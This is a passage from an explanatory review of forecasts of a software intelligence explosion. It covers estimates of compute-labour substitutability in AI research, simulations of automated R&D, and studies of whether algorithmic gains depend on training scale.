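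Estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to 0. Davidson borrows Charles Jones's 2003 explanation that firms can't make much use of extra workers at first, but later invent ways of working that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. It may take longer, because the laboratory would have to find ways to replace experiments with reasoning, and checking a new research method could itself take experiments. In an extreme case, which Davidson credits to Ryan Greenblatt, enough AI researchers could work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson accepts that this isn't feasible in practice. AI researchers also run on chips, so this would use far more compute than the experiment it replaced.

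Factory data show the effect of having more workers, but not of having smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how fast progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Nobody has observed such a laboratory, so this figure is an informed guess.

In the CES formula the limit is proportional to compute, so researchers who merely work faster bring the laboratory closer to the limit without raising it. But researchers who learn twice as much from each experiment in effect double the laboratory's compute, which doubles the limit. Davidson expects better software to help in the same way by reducing the compute each experiment needs. He also doubts that progress depends on near-frontier experiments, because progress continued while the number of such experiments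 the world could run was falling.

Davidson puts more weight on how low the implied limits are. If ρ is −0.4, the limit is only about six times today's pace. He finds any limit below 10 times implausible and doubts limits below 30. Unlimited researchers could improve every part of the software, design better experiments and stop each one as soon as the answer was clear, while a washing machine factory has much less to gain from that kind of attention.

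This is the weakest of Davidson's main arguments, since it rests on intuition and on conversations with AI researchers. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low limit. His intuition also doesn't settle the value of ρ, because the limit also depends on compute's weight in the formula, a, which he sets at 0.5. If a is 0.25, a ρ of −0.4 gives a limit of 32, the same as a ρ of −0.2 gives when a is 0.5. So someone could agree with Davidson about the limit and still use Epoch's manufacturing figure for ρ.

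Finally, Davidson questions whether AI research is limited by its weakest link. He suggests a "strongest link" framing, in which there are several routes to much better AI and only one has to work, so compute is a bottleneck only if it blocks every route. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better experiments, build better tools around existing models, or use models to produce training data for their successors.

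But the routes may not be independent. A laboratory has to run a model to find out whether a new tool helps, and generating training data takes inference compute. A route that needs little compute may also run out of easy gains, and the laboratory would then have to return to routes that need more. The argument is a good reason to expect some progress without large experiments, but it doesn't establish how much.

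Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He thinks the exact value matters little while AI systems supply 10 to 1,000 times as much labour as people do, but matters a lot once they supply 100,000 times as much. However, it already makes a substantial difference at a thousand times today's labour, when research is about 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, by his 100,000-fold threshold, at 10–40%.

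### Slow companies and fast ones

Davidson's confidence comes partly from imagining what abundant researchers could do. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest imagining the opposite in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They compare three companies with the same total compute but very different staff. The H100 in the table is a widely used Nvidia chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
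|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like the median at a leading AI company | A leading AI company's usual mix | All like the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips multiplied by years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. SlowCorp's staff, by contrast, work as if they thought 50 times more slowly than NormalCorp's.

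Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If so, he argues, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as productive as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks slow staff would cripple a company but fast staff would add little has to explain why today's researchers happen to be at the point where extra speed stops helping.

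An economist could explain this by saying that if compute and labour are complements, losing labour hurts more than gaining it helps. With ρ at −0.4, a company with a hundredth of the labour is about 25 times slower, while one with a hundred times the labour is only about 4 times faster. Companies' choices about how much to spend on chips and on people would also explain why they are near the turning point today.

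Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this objection with wheat, which loses most of its yield with a hundredth of the water but gains little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt doubts that AI research works like this. The compute available for it has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and neither compute nor researchers' work became useless. He adds that companies can't hire researchers who think much faster, even if they want to.

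One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the post replies that the industry adapted to this growth over many years. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and no time to finish an ordinary training run. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated its routine tests and learned to train models in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much. This weakens Greenblatt's comparison, because part of SlowCorp's trouble comes from the sudden change and isn't evidence of the value of faster researchers. Another commenter objects that the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has not grown by seven orders of magnitude.

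The thought experiment shows that a very low limit on progress has awkward consequences. But it can't establish whether AutomatedCorp would be 5 times or 20 times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt thinks much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over that number.

### A simulation of the first year

Davidson and Houlden tried to quantify this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. From then on, the stock of chips stays fixed. Software improves according to the research equation, with σ equal to 1 and cognitive labour rising in proportion to software quality. They ran the simulation many times, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges.

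The first input is how much software progress speeds up on the first day. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They draw on a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of AI progress to software and half to compute, so they convert this average to a tenfold speed-up in software. When the researchers estimated each source of improvement separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up.

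The second input is r, which here measures the returns to cognitive labour alone and so equals labour's weight times λ/β. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch's figure for image recognition and adjust it in five steps.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Researchers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
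| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| There are no larger machines to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

They use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump.

The reduction in r from 4 to 3 looks too small. Davidson and Houlden give compute and labour equal weight. If compute had grown only as fast as the number of researchers, it would account for half of past progress, and r should fall from 4 to 2. By Greenblatt's figure, compute grew much faster than the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller cut partly by arguing that near-frontier experiments are the most important ones and that their number has not risen. But Davidson had argued in April that laboratories might not need such experiments. If we cut r to 2 at this step and keep the later adjustments in proportion,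 it ends at about 0.8, and progress slows after the initial jump.

The third input is how much software can still improve. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first fully automated researcher takes about 10²⁸ FLOPs to train. They estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴, so matching human learning would make training roughly 10,000 times as efficient. They expect that AI could go well beyond this, because people learn from little data, much of it irrelevant to their work, and brains have physical constraints that software does not. In total, they allow for 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement. They say this range involves a fair amount of guesswork and call it a massive remaining uncertainty.

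The results are in years of AI progress at the recent rate, when effective training compute grew about tenfold a year.

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden advise taking at most one significant figure seriously, so they report roughly 60% and 20%. Allowing for the time needed to retrain models hardly changes the results. When they let AI speed up research gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years' progress in one rises to 32%, partly because that version starts with more favourable inputs. All the figures assume no pauses for safety checks and no growth in compute.

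The 60% is consistent with Davidson's earlier 10–40% because it refers to a smaller increase in effective training compute. It covers three years of progress, or a thousandfold increase, while his definition of an explosion requires five years' worth, or a 100,000-fold increase.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* later found two problems with earlier forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Some of them used estimates of software progress that were too low, and correcting these makes an explosion more likely. But they also ignored improvements that help only at large scale, which would make it harder to speed up software progress without more training compute. Epoch considers the evidence for that bottleneck shaky and does not settle the net effect.

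The assumption that σ equals 1 may matter even more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this assumption for technology in general and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because salaries make up about 70% of research spending. If λ is 1, a thousand times as much cognitive labour makes research about 126 times as fast. With the same weight but a σ of 0.5, which Benjamin Jones prefers, even unlimited cognitive labour makes research only 3.3 times as fast. Whitfill and Wu found that compute and labour were strong substitutes when they measured raw compute, but that σ was close to zero when they allowed for the rising cost of frontier-scale experiments.

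In Davidson and Houlden's model, a lower σ, which means a lower ρ, reduces the later acceleration more than the initial jump. The AI workforce is 30 times as large and 30 times as fast as the human one. With their median λ of 0.6, that is about 230 times as much effective labour. If ρ is 0, research becomes 15 times as fast. If ρ is −0.2, the lower end of Davidson's preferred range, research still becomes 7.5 times as fast, close to the model's median of 8.

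After that, however, the outlook is much worse. With ρ at −0.2 and their median β of 0.25, each extra 1% of software quality speeds up research by only about 0.15%, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it by 0.25%. Progress therefore slows from the first day, and software doubles about 14 times in the first year, compared with the 24 doublings they estimate are needed for three years of overall progress. With r near the top of their range, progress would still accelerate for a while.

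## Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Neither side had an estimate of σ from an AI laboratory. Epoch AI used an estimate from manufacturing, and Davidson, in his note for Forethought, gave reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research.

The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* see some truth in both positions. The paper concludes that compute for experiments will probably be a bottleneck, but that AI systems could learn much more from the same compute, using much the same methods that Davidson lists.

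### What spending reveals about σ

Researchers can't estimate σ from interviews. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from how laboratories responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff.

A laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will buy chips until the last dollar spent on them adds as much research as the last dollar spent on staff. In the CES formula, this gives

K/L = [a/(1 − a) · w/p]^σ

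where K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the cost of one employee and p is the price of compute. Taking logarithms turns it into a straight line:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

The slope of the line is σ. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the ratio of a laboratory's compute spending to its wage spending falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. They took pay from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial accounts where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.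 They gave each company its own constant so that lasting differences between companies would not affect the slope.

The result was a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, compute and labour are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure of compute. As models get larger, a laboratory may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. So they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments on a scale close to that of the largest training runs:

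E = x · K/T

Here T is training compute and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If research compute equals training compute and x is 1, the laboratory can run one experiment at full scale. If a run a thousandth of that size is just as informative, x is 1,000 and the laboratory can run a thousand. Each experiment costs pT/x, and the same reasoning about costs gives

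ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a laboratory needs staff and experiments in fixed proportions, so hiring more people without running more experiments adds nothing.

The two estimates differ because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Over the same years, laboratories spent more and more on compute relative to staff. This shift suggests that compute can replace other inputs if we use the price of raw compute, since laboratories spent more on it as it got cheaper. If we use the price of an experiment, laboratories spent more even as the price rose, which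 suggests that they can't manage without experiments.

Whitfill and Wu checked both estimates in several ways.

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024, when AI may already have helped with research | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

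The near-frontier estimate stays close to zero or below it. The raw-compute estimate is less certain, because the figure for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be 1 or less. Ordinary standard errors are also likely to be too small because the data cover only four companies. Whitfill and Wu give wider standard errors that allow for guesswork in the data, 0.66 for the main raw-compute estimate and 0.42 for the near-frontier one. The usual 95% range is still above 1 for raw compute and below 1 for near-frontier experiments.

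The method also assumes that laboratories could buy as much compute and hire as many people as they liked at the going price. But a fast-growing company may struggle to train and manage new staff, and it may buy chips partly to serve customers later. Like the factory data, the estimates can't show what much faster or cleverer researchers would do with the same chips.

### When growth can keep accelerating

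Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion depend on σ through labour's share of the sum inside the CES formula:

s = (1 − a)L^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

With research compute fixed, an extra 1% of algorithmic efficiency, A, brings an extra 1% of AI labour, which raises research effort by s% and the growth rate of A by λs%. The growing difficulty of finding ideas lowers the growth rate by β%, so growth speeds up as long as

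λs > β

As labour becomes abundant, s rises towards 1 if σ is above 1 (substitutes), stays at 1 − a if σ equals 1, and falls towards zero if σ is below 1 (complements). These limits give the three conditions stated earlier: λ > β for substitutes, (1 − a)λ > β when σ equals 1, and β < 0 for complements.

If σ is 2.58, limited compute would not prevent an explosion, and whether one happened would depend on whether λ exceeds β. If σ is close to zero and the number of experiments is fixed, extra AI researchers would add almost nothing once experiments were the scarce input, so progress would not speed up even temporarily.

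### If better algorithms make experiments cheaper

These conditions assume that better algorithms give a laboratory more AI researchers but no more experiments. One reader of an early draft of Whitfill and Wu's paper questioned this assumption. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model, the same chips should be able to run twice as many experiments that consist of training one.

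If so, A multiplies both inputs. Since doubling both inputs in the CES formula doubles the output, writing F for the formula and L₀ for the number of AI researchers at the start gives

R = F(A · K, A · L₀) = A · F(K, L₀)

Research effort now rises in proportion to A whatever σ is, and growth accelerates if λ > β. Even if compute and labour are strong complements, neither limits the other, because neither becomes relatively scarce. In the earlier example with ρ = −0.2, β = 0.4 and λ = 1, growth peaked at only 11% above its starting rate. With the same values, growth explodes if better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs as fast as they add researchers.

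The weak point is the assumption that experiments and AI researchers become more efficient together. Many experiments train models, whereas AI researchers are trained models that a laboratory runs. The Muon optimizer roughly halves the compute needed for training but doesn't directly reduce the compute needed to run a model of a given size. If we measure the two efficiencies separately, each with its own β, the one that improves more slowly limits overall progress when σ is below 1. An explosion then requires λ to exceed β for both, unless AI researchers could become explosively more efficient even with a fixed research effort.

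The argument also fails if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms make the laboratory's research compute go further, but they do the same for its largest training run:

E = x · (A · K)/(A · T) = x · K/T

A cancels out. With the same chips, better algorithms make the laboratory's largest model more capable, but an experiment a tenth of that model's size still takes a tenth of its compute. The number of experiments stays fixed, so the limit applies again, and growth can accelerate forever only if β is negative.

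A laboratory could avoid this for a while by keeping its largest model at the same level of capability and using less and less compute to train models at that level. Its experiments would need less compute too. This would give it more AI researchers rather than smarter ones, but it could later apply all the efficiency gains to one large training run. The plan depends on discoveries made at small scale still working at large scale.

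AI systems might also get better at extrapolating from small experiments, which would raise x. Whitfill and Wu hold x fixed, which assumes that AI researchers are no better at this than people. If x rose in proportion to A, the number of useful experiments would grow as fast as the number of researchers, and the condition would again be λ > β. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how large an experiment has to be before researchers can learn anything from it about the largest models.

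The reader's objection also affects the estimate of σ. If algorithms made experiments cheaper, the effective price of compute fell faster than the rental price of chips. Whitfill and Wu responded by assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months and lowering the price of compute to match. The raw-compute estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Their paper includes the same figures among its robustness checks and describes the result as qualitatively similar, although the estimate moved from above 1 (substitutes) to below 1 (complements).

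This correction seems to be incomplete. If better algorithms make each chip go further, the laboratory has more effective compute as well as cheaper effective compute, so A belongs on both sides of the equation:

ln(A · K/L) = σ ln(A · w/p) + constant

Whitfill and Wu appear to have added A only to the right side of the equation. Adding the same upward trend to both sides moves the slope towards 1 but should not move it past 1. A rough calculation from the trends behind their two estimates puts σ at about 1.5. The exact value matters less here than before, because if better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs and add researchers at the same rate, growth can accelerate whether σ is above or below 1.

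### How laboratories divide their compute

Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they divided each company's training compute, taken from Epoch AI's database, by three. They chose three because the news outlet The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They call research compute their coarsest variable. Because they assume the ratio of research to training compute (K/T) is always a third, the number of near-frontier experiments in their data is the same for every company and every year.

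Experiments probably made up much more than a third of OpenAI's spending on training and research compute in 2024. Epoch AI used reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion that year on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which brings research spending in 2024 to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, and much of the "training" may have been experiments.

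Epoch estimated the cost of the final training runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. It estimated the other models' costs from the FLOPs used to train them. Together, the final runs for released models cost only about $500 million. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses these disclosures to make the same comparison between final runs and total R&D compute spending.

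| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Other spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, final runs account for at least 12.2%. The table measures spending, so it also overstates how much computing went into experiments. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers wait between runs or fix failed ones.

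Even so, OpenAI's other spending was more than nine times its spending on final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of spending on final runs. An error of this kind doesn't affect the slope of the regression if it is the same every year, because multiplying all the research compute figures by 28 changes only the constant. Lasting differences between companies don't affect the slope either, because each company has its own constant.

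A change over time in the ratio of research to training compute could distort the estimate of σ more. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, staff numbers grow tenfold and the largest training run grows 10,000-fold. If that ratio stays constant, research compute per employee grows 1,000-fold as its relative price falls tenfold, which implies a σ of 3. Meanwhile, a near-frontier experiment becomes 1,000 times more expensive relative to pay, and the number of experiments per employee falls to a tenth of its earlier level, which implies a σ of 0.33.

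| Ratio of research to training compute | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to a tenth | 2 | 0.67 |
| Stays the same | 3 | 0.33 |
| Rises tenfold | 4 | 0 |

In this example, the two estimates move further apart as the ratio rises and closer together as it falls. But in every row, raw compute remains a substitute for labour and near-frontier experiments remain a complement. Both results hold because spending on research compute has grown faster than spending on staff. They would reverse only if the ratio fell more than a hundredfold, and they would reverse together. Better figures for research compute would therefore improve the estimates of σ, but we couldn't use them to decide whether raw compute or near-frontier experiments is the right input to measure.

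The effect on Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate is harder to predict, because their regression has a separate term for training compute. If the ratio had risen exactly in step with training compute, that term would have absorbed the change and σ would have stayed the same. Other patterns could have raised or lowered σ.

Estimating research compute by dividing training compute by three also weakens a test that favors the near-frontier version. Whitfill and Wu note that, if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ. It changes σ a great deal, which counts against the raw-compute version. But because the research figures are calculated from the training figures, any error in a training figure enters both sides of the near-frontier regression. This makes training compute look more important than it is and pulls σ down.

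There is little evidence on how the ratio has changed. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI has pointed out that available compute has grown relative to the size of training runs. That suggests the ratio may have risen recently, but GPT-5 came out after Whitfill and Wu's data end. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though that includes compute for serving customers.

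The division of spending between staff and compute matters most directly if σ equals 1. Cunningham and colleagues note that s then equals labour's share of research spending, if the company minimises its costs. Davidson and Houlden set s at a half. OpenAI reportedly paid about $700 million in salaries in 2024, and on Epoch's figures it spent about $4.5 billion on research and development compute, excluding final training runs. If salaries were 40% of total pay, as Whitfill and Wu assume, staff cost $1.75 billion, or 28% of combined spending on staff and compute.

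If labour's share is 28%, growth accelerates only if λ/β is more than 3.6. If the share is a half, the ratio only has to exceed 2. Eth and Davidson's best guess for λ/β, before they allowed for compute, was between 1 and 4, so at a 28% share an explosion would need a value near the top of their range. The 28% is rough, since it includes staff who do no research, and companies may hold back from hiring for reasons other than pay. But it suggests that compute could prevent an explosion even if σ is as high as 1.

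### Experiments on the researchers themselves

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the attempt to estimate σ from prices inconclusive. They think it is still unclear whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow, which is where the two regressions differ. Past spending is a poor guide because staff, research compute and training compute grew together. An experiment could vary one while holding the others fixed.

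Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill suggested in 2025 randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. They also proposed testing whether algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones. They acknowledged that a test at the scale of the largest models takes as much compute as training one, so very few organisations could run it.

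Cunningham and colleagues would vary both labour and compute. Suppose some teams have two researchers and others have 20, and half the teams of each size get ten times as many chips. If σ is below 1, the extra chips should raise output by a larger percentage in the large teams, because they are shorter of compute. If σ is above 1, the small teams should see the larger percentage gain. The comparison between team sizes would also reflect how much the researchers' parallel work overlaps, and the experimenters would have to separate that from the effect of scarce compute.

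Paying for enough human teams would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead. An experimenter could set the same research problem hundreds of times, varying the number of agents and the compute for their experiments. Agents may run experiments that a good human researcher would skip, so the result might not apply to people. But the debate over an intelligence explosion is mainly about research that AI systems do, so an estimate for agents may be more useful, if someone repeats it as the agents improve.

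The cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The answer about doubling both would give λ. The other two answers would show how much each input contributes and, in principle, how easily one replaces the other.

Davidson's complaint about factory data applies here too, because doubling is too small a change to reveal much about σ. If λ is 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, doubling the researchers alone raises the pace by 33% when σ is 0.5, by 41% when it is 1 and by 47% when it is 2.58. Few managers could guess precisely enough to tell these cases apart. They might notice if σ were close to zero, because extra researchers would then be useless without more compute. A question about 100 times as many researchers would separate the cases much better, since the pace would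 rise about 2-fold, 10-fold or 35-fold. But no manager has ever run a laboratory that grew so much while its chips stayed the same.

Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned to run randomised trials to measure σ. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments at the leading labs as future work.

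## Whether discoveries depend on large experiments

Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ falls to about zero when they count only near-frontier experiments. Scarce compute would matter much less if researchers could find and check the same improvements in small experiments, because a laboratory can run thousands of them.

### The XLab study

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes how a team at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) sorts algorithmic improvements into two classes. Compute-independent improvements help at every scale. Compute-dependent ones do little for small models, or even make them worse, but save a lot of compute in large ones. The team measures an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute needed to reach a given level of performance without the improvement, divided by the compute needed with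 it. Muon's gain is about 1.9, based on Moonshot's figures.

The most important compute-dependent improvement is the Transformer, which replaced networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time, while a Transformer processes all the tokens at once during training, which suits modern chips. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) use the translation tests in the original Transformer paper to estimate its gain in compute efficiency. The smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to do at least as well as an older system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, about a 23-fold gain. The larger one matched a system that took about 50 times as much compute. For mixture-of-experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of a model's many subnetworks, they estimate about a sevenfold gain. Josephson credits compute-dependent improvements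 with perhaps 99% of the total gain over the years.

The team also trained a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent changes together gave a gain of 3.5: layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range; rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position; and FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory. Multi-query attention, which the team classed as compute-dependent, gave no gain in training. Josephson concluded that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that this makes a software intelligence explosion harder to achieve.

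Critics replied that researchers may find an improvement at a much smaller scale than the one where it pays off most. The team's own figures support this, since the gain was already about 23-fold at the scale of the smaller Transformer. That model's training run would take a single H100 a couple of hours, and Kimi K2's run was about a million times as large. Researchers also first tried mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention in runs that were tiny by today's standards. The critics added that the test of multi-query attention was poor, because the method saves memory when a trained model is running, but the team measured how well models learned in training. Engineers can calculate much of that memory saving on paper.

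In a revised version of the paper, Sanderson and colleagues accept that researchers often first identify compute-dependent improvements in smaller experiments. The label "compute-dependent" now refers to the scale at which the largest benefits appear and researchers can confirm them. In the team's tests at two model sizes, the compute-dependent changes made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about level with the baseline. That trend fits the definition, but the changes have not yet shown a benefit, even in the larger model.

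Josephson also points out that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. He thinks such mid-scale runs probably give researchers enough information to spot promising compute-dependent ideas. So both sides accept that discoveries don't require full frontier runs, but they disagree about how much smaller the experiments can be.

### Where the measured gains came from

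Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which improvements were responsible. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error.

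| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Original (sinusoidal) position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 |

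Even these gains overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 gives a factor of 3.55, but undoing all four at once lost only a factor of 1.33. An older component may work worse alongside newer ones than it did in its original design, so undoing changes one at a time can exaggerate how much each contributes.

The small modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

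Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they varied the size of the models. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs over a similar range. In both designs, the error falls towards an unavoidable floor as training compute, T, rises:

error − floor = B · T^(−α)

Here B is a constant, and α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the distance to the floor takes about 1,700 times the compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times with an LSTM. If T is the LSTM's compute, the Transformer's advantage grows as T^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about T^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in T. The advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of error and 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gives an early Transformer an advantage of about 350-fold.

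A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data contributed a factor of 3.7 at that scale, and all other improvements contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied by the Transformer's contribution, these give a total gain of about 3,360. The Transformer and the better rule account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

Progress was much slower at small scale. The paper's first version had larger totals, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of that version, attributes 91% of the gain at the 2025 frontier to the same two changes.

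| Version of the paper | Gain at the frontier | Gain at a small fixed scale |
|---|---|---|
| First, up to 2025 | 21,400-fold | 155-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOPs |
| Revised, 2012 to 2023 | 3,360-fold | About 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOPs |

Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper for growth of 2.5 times a year at frontier scale and 1.5 times at small scale. The revised figures are about 2.1 and 1.3 times. Even at small scale, much of the gain came from the Transformer.

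The frontier totals depend on a long extrapolation, since the 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger than the biggest runs in the experiments. Varying the difference between the two values of α by 25% in either direction gives revised totals from 485 to nearly 36,000. Gundlach and colleagues also accept that more careful tuning might improve the LSTM. But the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range of totals, so this finding is firmer than any of the totals themselves.

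### What small runs can predict

The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an old type of Nvidia chip. A laboratory can therefore notice that an improvement grows with scale by training several small models of different sizes and comparing the slopes, without a large run. Predicting how large the gain will be at the frontier is much harder. Gundlach and colleagues also knew in advance which design had won, whereas a laboratory has to pick the winner from many candidates.

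OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecast covered one training method. Choosing between two methods whose performance improves at similar rates with added compute requires more precise forecasts.

Small runs have also misled researchers. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Under their rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. Under DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla rule, it should increase both about 3.2-fold. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, a laboratory that follows the older rule uses only 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10²⁰ FLOPs, but 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10²². Later researchers traced the error partly to the small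 size of OpenAI's models and partly to avoidable choices, such as leaving some parameters out of the count. A more careful analysis might have come closer to the right rule without larger runs.

A change that helps in small experiments can even hurt in large ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, reports that removing poor text from the training data helps when compute is small but hurts when there is enough of it. A laboratory that tested a filter at only one small scale would wrongly choose to use it in a large training run. Tests at several scales might reveal the trend, but researchers would still have to judge at what scale the benefit disappears.

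Forethought also compares two estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts. The gain grows with compute in both, but it is 7-fold at 10²² FLOPs in one and 20-fold at only 10²⁰ FLOPs in the other. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain, so they may have understated how much progress depends on scale.

Muon fits this pattern, since most of its gain remained at much larger scale, but only after Moonshot fixed faults that appeared in bigger models. Better researchers could probably learn more from small runs and waste fewer large ones. They are less likely to be able to skip a fairly large test before committing months of compute to a new method.

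### When algorithms outrun compute

Even a laboratory that found every improvement in small runs might not have enough compute to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this in an appendix. Researchers usually assume that capability, C, is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, or C = A · T. The appendix considers an extreme alternative:
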